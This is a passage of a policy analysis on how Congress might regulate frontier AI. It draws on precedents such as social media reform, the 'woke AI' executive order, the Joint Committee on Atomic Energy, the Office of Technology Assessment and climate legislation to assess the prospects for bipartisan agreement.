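Carlton and Neikrie (2023), in *To Move Forward with AI, Look to the Fight for Social Media Reform*, argued that Congress had little time to act before AI became too entangled with the economy and politics for anyone to hold its makers accountable. Both worked for groups that campaign for social media reform. They called for rules on product design, access for outside researchers, and a duty for companies to put users' interests ahead of profit. At the May 2025 hearing, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said more bluntly, "This is an industry that has fooled us once."

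The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank often skeptical of technology regulation, rejects the premise that regulating social media earlier would necessarily have helped. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* argues that people would first have had to agree on what a better online world looked like and how to get there, and the rules would then have had to work as intended. People still disagree about how much content platforms should remove. Most want a national privacy law, but Congress cannot agree on preemption or on whether individuals may sue. ITIF also points out that a law against online sex trafficking can put sex workers in danger.

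FOSTA's record supports that last point, and preemption has divided Congress on AI just as it did on privacy. ITIF's point about a better world is much weaker for frontier AI, because hardly anyone would prefer a world in which chatbots help people make biological weapons. ITIF wants the government to start with specific harms that markets handle badly, and this is one of them, because most victims of such a weapon would not be the developer's customers.

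Waiting also made agreement on social media harder. In 2015, 74 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country, according to *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, an essay from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies. By 2018, 64 percent of Republicans believed that social media platforms favored liberal views. A content moderation law would have faced less party conflict in 2015, but few members of Congress were asking for one.

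Both sides of this dispute overlook Section 230, which Congress enacted eight years before Facebook existed and has since changed only narrowly. An early AI law could be equally hard to revise. That is a good reason to pass one that sets useful duties and to be wary of one that mainly blocks state laws.

Carlton and Neikrie also called bills about design the most effective kind so far. Of their two examples, the Kids Online Safety Act has not become law, and a federal court blocked a California code for children's privacy and safety before it took effect. The federal laws that passed mostly dealt with particular kinds of illegal content. Design rules may be better policy, but they have been harder to enact and to defend in court.

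### The four lessons from CSIS

In his 2023 CSIS essay, Michael Frank predicted that regulating content was "likely to shatter any bipartisan consensus" on AI. The failure to change Section 230 supports this. Frank dates the point of no return to 2021, when Twitter and Facebook banned Trump and vaccine misinformation spread, but the parties were already making opposite complaints in 2020. The sponsors of frontier AI bills have mostly left content out, so the prediction has not yet been tested on AI. Their talks still ran into trouble over preemption and how strict the rules should be.

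Frank's lesson about liability has held up better. He expected AI to raise the same unanswered questions as older software about who is liable for harm. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, prosecutors charged the person in the driver's seat, not the company. Bills that would let victims sue have struggled in both social media and AI, including the STOP CSAM Act and Blackburn's deepfakes bill.

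The most relevant lesson for frontier safety is that voluntary cooperation shouldn't replace binding duties. Many firms joined a federal program for sharing information about cyber threats, but a 2020 inspector general's report found that few had shared anything useful. Frank argues that aviation does better because companies send reports to Mitre, a nonprofit research organization, which circulates them without names. Congress has also had trouble getting information from companies, for reasons that had little to do with party. It learned about Facebook's research on teenagers from a whistleblower, and OpenAI answered House Democrats' questions this summer without releasing the logs they wanted.

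Frank's remaining lesson is that antitrust authorities have enough power but may hesitate to use it. This matters less for AI safety, since more competition would not make a model safer. But antitrust is an example of policy that survived a change of president. The Justice Department sued Google under Trump, tried the case under Biden, and won a ruling in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search.

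### "Woke AI" and the censorship inquiries

The dispute over speech has reached AI policy through government purchasing. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order Trump signed on July 23, 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. A model must be truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty, and ideologically neutral, which means developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of an ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion, and one of the failures it cites is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images.

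The order is narrower than its title suggests. It exempts some national security systems and says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. Vendors can show compliance by disclosing a model's standing instructions or test results. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported that Trump went further at the signing, encouraging all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology."

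House Republicans had already begun to investigate whether the Biden administration had pressed companies to censor AI. Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, sent requests to 16 companies, including Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* reported that the requests covered communications about limiting "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination." It called them subpoenas, but the House Judiciary Committee lists them as letters dated March 13, 2025. That November, OpenAI did get a subpoena about its dealings with foreign governments over their speech rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s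 CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025).

Democrats and Republicans make opposing complaints about biased chatbots, as they do about social media moderation. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that prominent Democrats have criticized AI for reproducing the racial and gender biases in its training data. A developer that corrects for those biases may be doing what Republicans call woke. Among participants in their experiment who had read no warning about bias, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party.

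So far, the order and the inquiries mainly affect what chatbots say. They don't stop an agency from testing whether a model can help build a weapon. The order makes disclosure a condition of sale, and safety rules could do the same. But the dispute could spread to safety work. Companies use similar training methods to make a model refuse to give a recipe for nerve gas and refuse to tell a racist joke, so a badly worded rule against biased refusals could also discourage refusals of dangerous requests. Companies that expect Congress to demand their correspondence may also tell government testers less. If one agency judged both political bias and safety, a party that distrusted its findings on bias would probably distrust its findings on safety too.

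Democrats plan to investigate other subjects next year, such as data centers, surveillance, and the White House's ties to industry, according to the plans collected by Hendrix and Jackson.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Elissa Slotkin's plan for a joint committee on AI borrows from the oversight of atomic energy rather than social media. Slotkin (2026) wants the committee to have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight." *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reports that she also wants an immediate pause on the most advanced models. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat who challenged Chuck Schumer for the party leadership, also proposed a bipartisan joint committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

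These plans for cooperation came with some partisan statements that will not help recruit Republicans. In a letter, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, suggested a Senate committee on AI, partly for "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Slotkin told Popli that Republicans "had their shot and they did absolutely nothing."

Party interest was also present in 1945. Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, proposed a joint committee weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, according to a history of the atomic committee in the Congressional Research Service's 2004 report *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. The Senate agreed without debate, but President Harry Truman's allies in the House preferred to keep the subject in committees that Democrats controlled. Congress created the committee the following year in a law that passed the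 Senate by unanimous consent and the House by 265 to 79. It had nine members from each chamber, five from the majority party and four from the minority in its early years.

The committee became one of the most powerful in the history of Congress. All bills on atomic energy went to it, and when the House and Senate passed different versions, its members negotiated the final text. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the nuclear program, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed," and from 1951 some of the agency's decisions had to wait while the committee considered blocking them. Observers credit the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, with saving the first nuclear submarine from opposition within the Navy, and with most of the civilian nuclear power program.

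Much of this power came from agreement among the committee's members, nearly all of whom wanted more nuclear energy, but that agreement also made them poor critics. The committee was a close ally of the agency, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Secrecy made outside criticism harder. Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat, had served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had. He found out only by joining the joint committee in 1971. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry." Congress abolished it in August 1977.

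Bipartisanship therefore didn't guarantee good oversight. Outside groups applied most of the pressure for safety, and the committee's members took up the concern only in the 1970s. An opposition party looking for the government's mistakes might have raised the dangers sooner, which supports the case for party competition.

A copy of the committee would also work differently today. The government owned most of the atomic program in 1946, but private companies build frontier models, so Congress would need a new law to make them keep a committee informed. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't block executive decisions without passing a law. Most members of Congress once deferred to the committee because they knew and cared little about atomic energy, which isn't true of AI today. The same party also controlled both chambers throughout the committee's existence. Supporters of intelligence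 reform have tried to reuse the model at least twice. The CIA's *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* records that Senator Mike Mansfield wanted a similar committee to oversee the agency. The commission on the September 11 attacks proposed one in 2004. Congress set up separate House and Senate intelligence committees in the 1970s and did not replace them with a joint one.

Secrecy would again be a problem. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call Schumer's private forums in 2023 a "consequential mistake." A committee that examines how models could help build weapons would have to hold some meetings in private, but it could still publish its conclusions and its members' votes so that voters could hold them responsible. Baird prefers a temporary commission of public officials and private experts, which could report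 quickly but couldn't write laws.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on technology, under a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats and of senators and representatives. The office's experts wrote about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to missile defense. In 1995 a new Republican majority cut off the office's funding, though a few Republicans tried to save it. Republicans had promised to shrink Congress's own budget, and critics said the reports took too long and repeated work done elsewhere. Some conservatives also remembered the office's doubts about President Ronald Reagan's missile defense plan.

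Republicans in Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment even though each party had an equal number of seats on its board. They kept the Congressional Budget Office, whose cost estimates members need when they write bills. Members could ignore a technology report without delaying anything. This suggests that an AI testing body would be safer from closure if other decisions depended on its work, for example if a developer had to submit its results before releasing a model. However, Republicans also wanted to save money by closing the technology office, and it might have survived if Congress had had a larger budget.

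### Climate change

Climate change shows that early agreement between the parties may not last. The Senate approved the first United Nations climate treaty in 1992 under a Republican president. In Gallup polls in the late 1990s, about half of each party thought global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. The next year, a bill to limit emissions passed the House 219 to 212 with eight Republican votes, then died in the Senate.

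Some of the causes of the partisan divide over climate change could recur with AI. The remedies for climate change required regulation, which many Republicans opposed whatever they thought of the science. A prominent Democrat, Al Gore, became the best-known advocate for action. Opponents argued that American limits would be pointless while China's emissions grew, and in 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones. An international scientific panel had been assessing the evidence since 1988, so shared measurements alone did not prevent the parties from dividing.

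Later events support the fear that one-party laws are fragile. Democrats passed large tax credits for clean energy in 2022 without any Republican votes, and Republicans ended or shortened many of them in 2025. They did so in the same package from which the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws.

AI differs from climate change in ways that could slow a partisan split. Coal and oil employ many people in Republican states, which gave their representatives a local reason to resist climate rules. AI developers employ few people in most districts, and voters in both parties dislike their data centers. But AI may divide the parties faster, since its effects are appearing within years.

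### What a few cases can show

People tend to pick the precedent that suits their proposal. In *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, Ramzanali (2025) cited railroad regulation to a House subcommittee as an example of bipartisan law restoring fairness. Farmers began organizing in 1867 and won state laws against unfair prices, but courts struck those laws down. Congress regulated the industry in 1887, so the case is equally an example of Congress taking 20 years to act.

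Five cases, however well chosen, are too few to separate the possible causes. If each of the table's seven points of comparison could take only two values, there would be 128 possible combinations, and social media, atomic energy, the technology office, climate change and railroads would cover at most five of them. The cases also affect each other, since members of Congress who believe they failed on social media may behave differently on AI for that reason alone.

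Changes within a single case can be more informative, because much else stays the same. For example, the House version of the Kids Online Safety Act gained Democratic votes after the deal on preemption, although the deal changed other provisions too. The next Congress may offer a similar test of the speech explanation. If a model-testing bill has sponsors from both parties, and one party's sponsors withdraw soon after someone adds a section on biased chatbots, speech is the likely reason.
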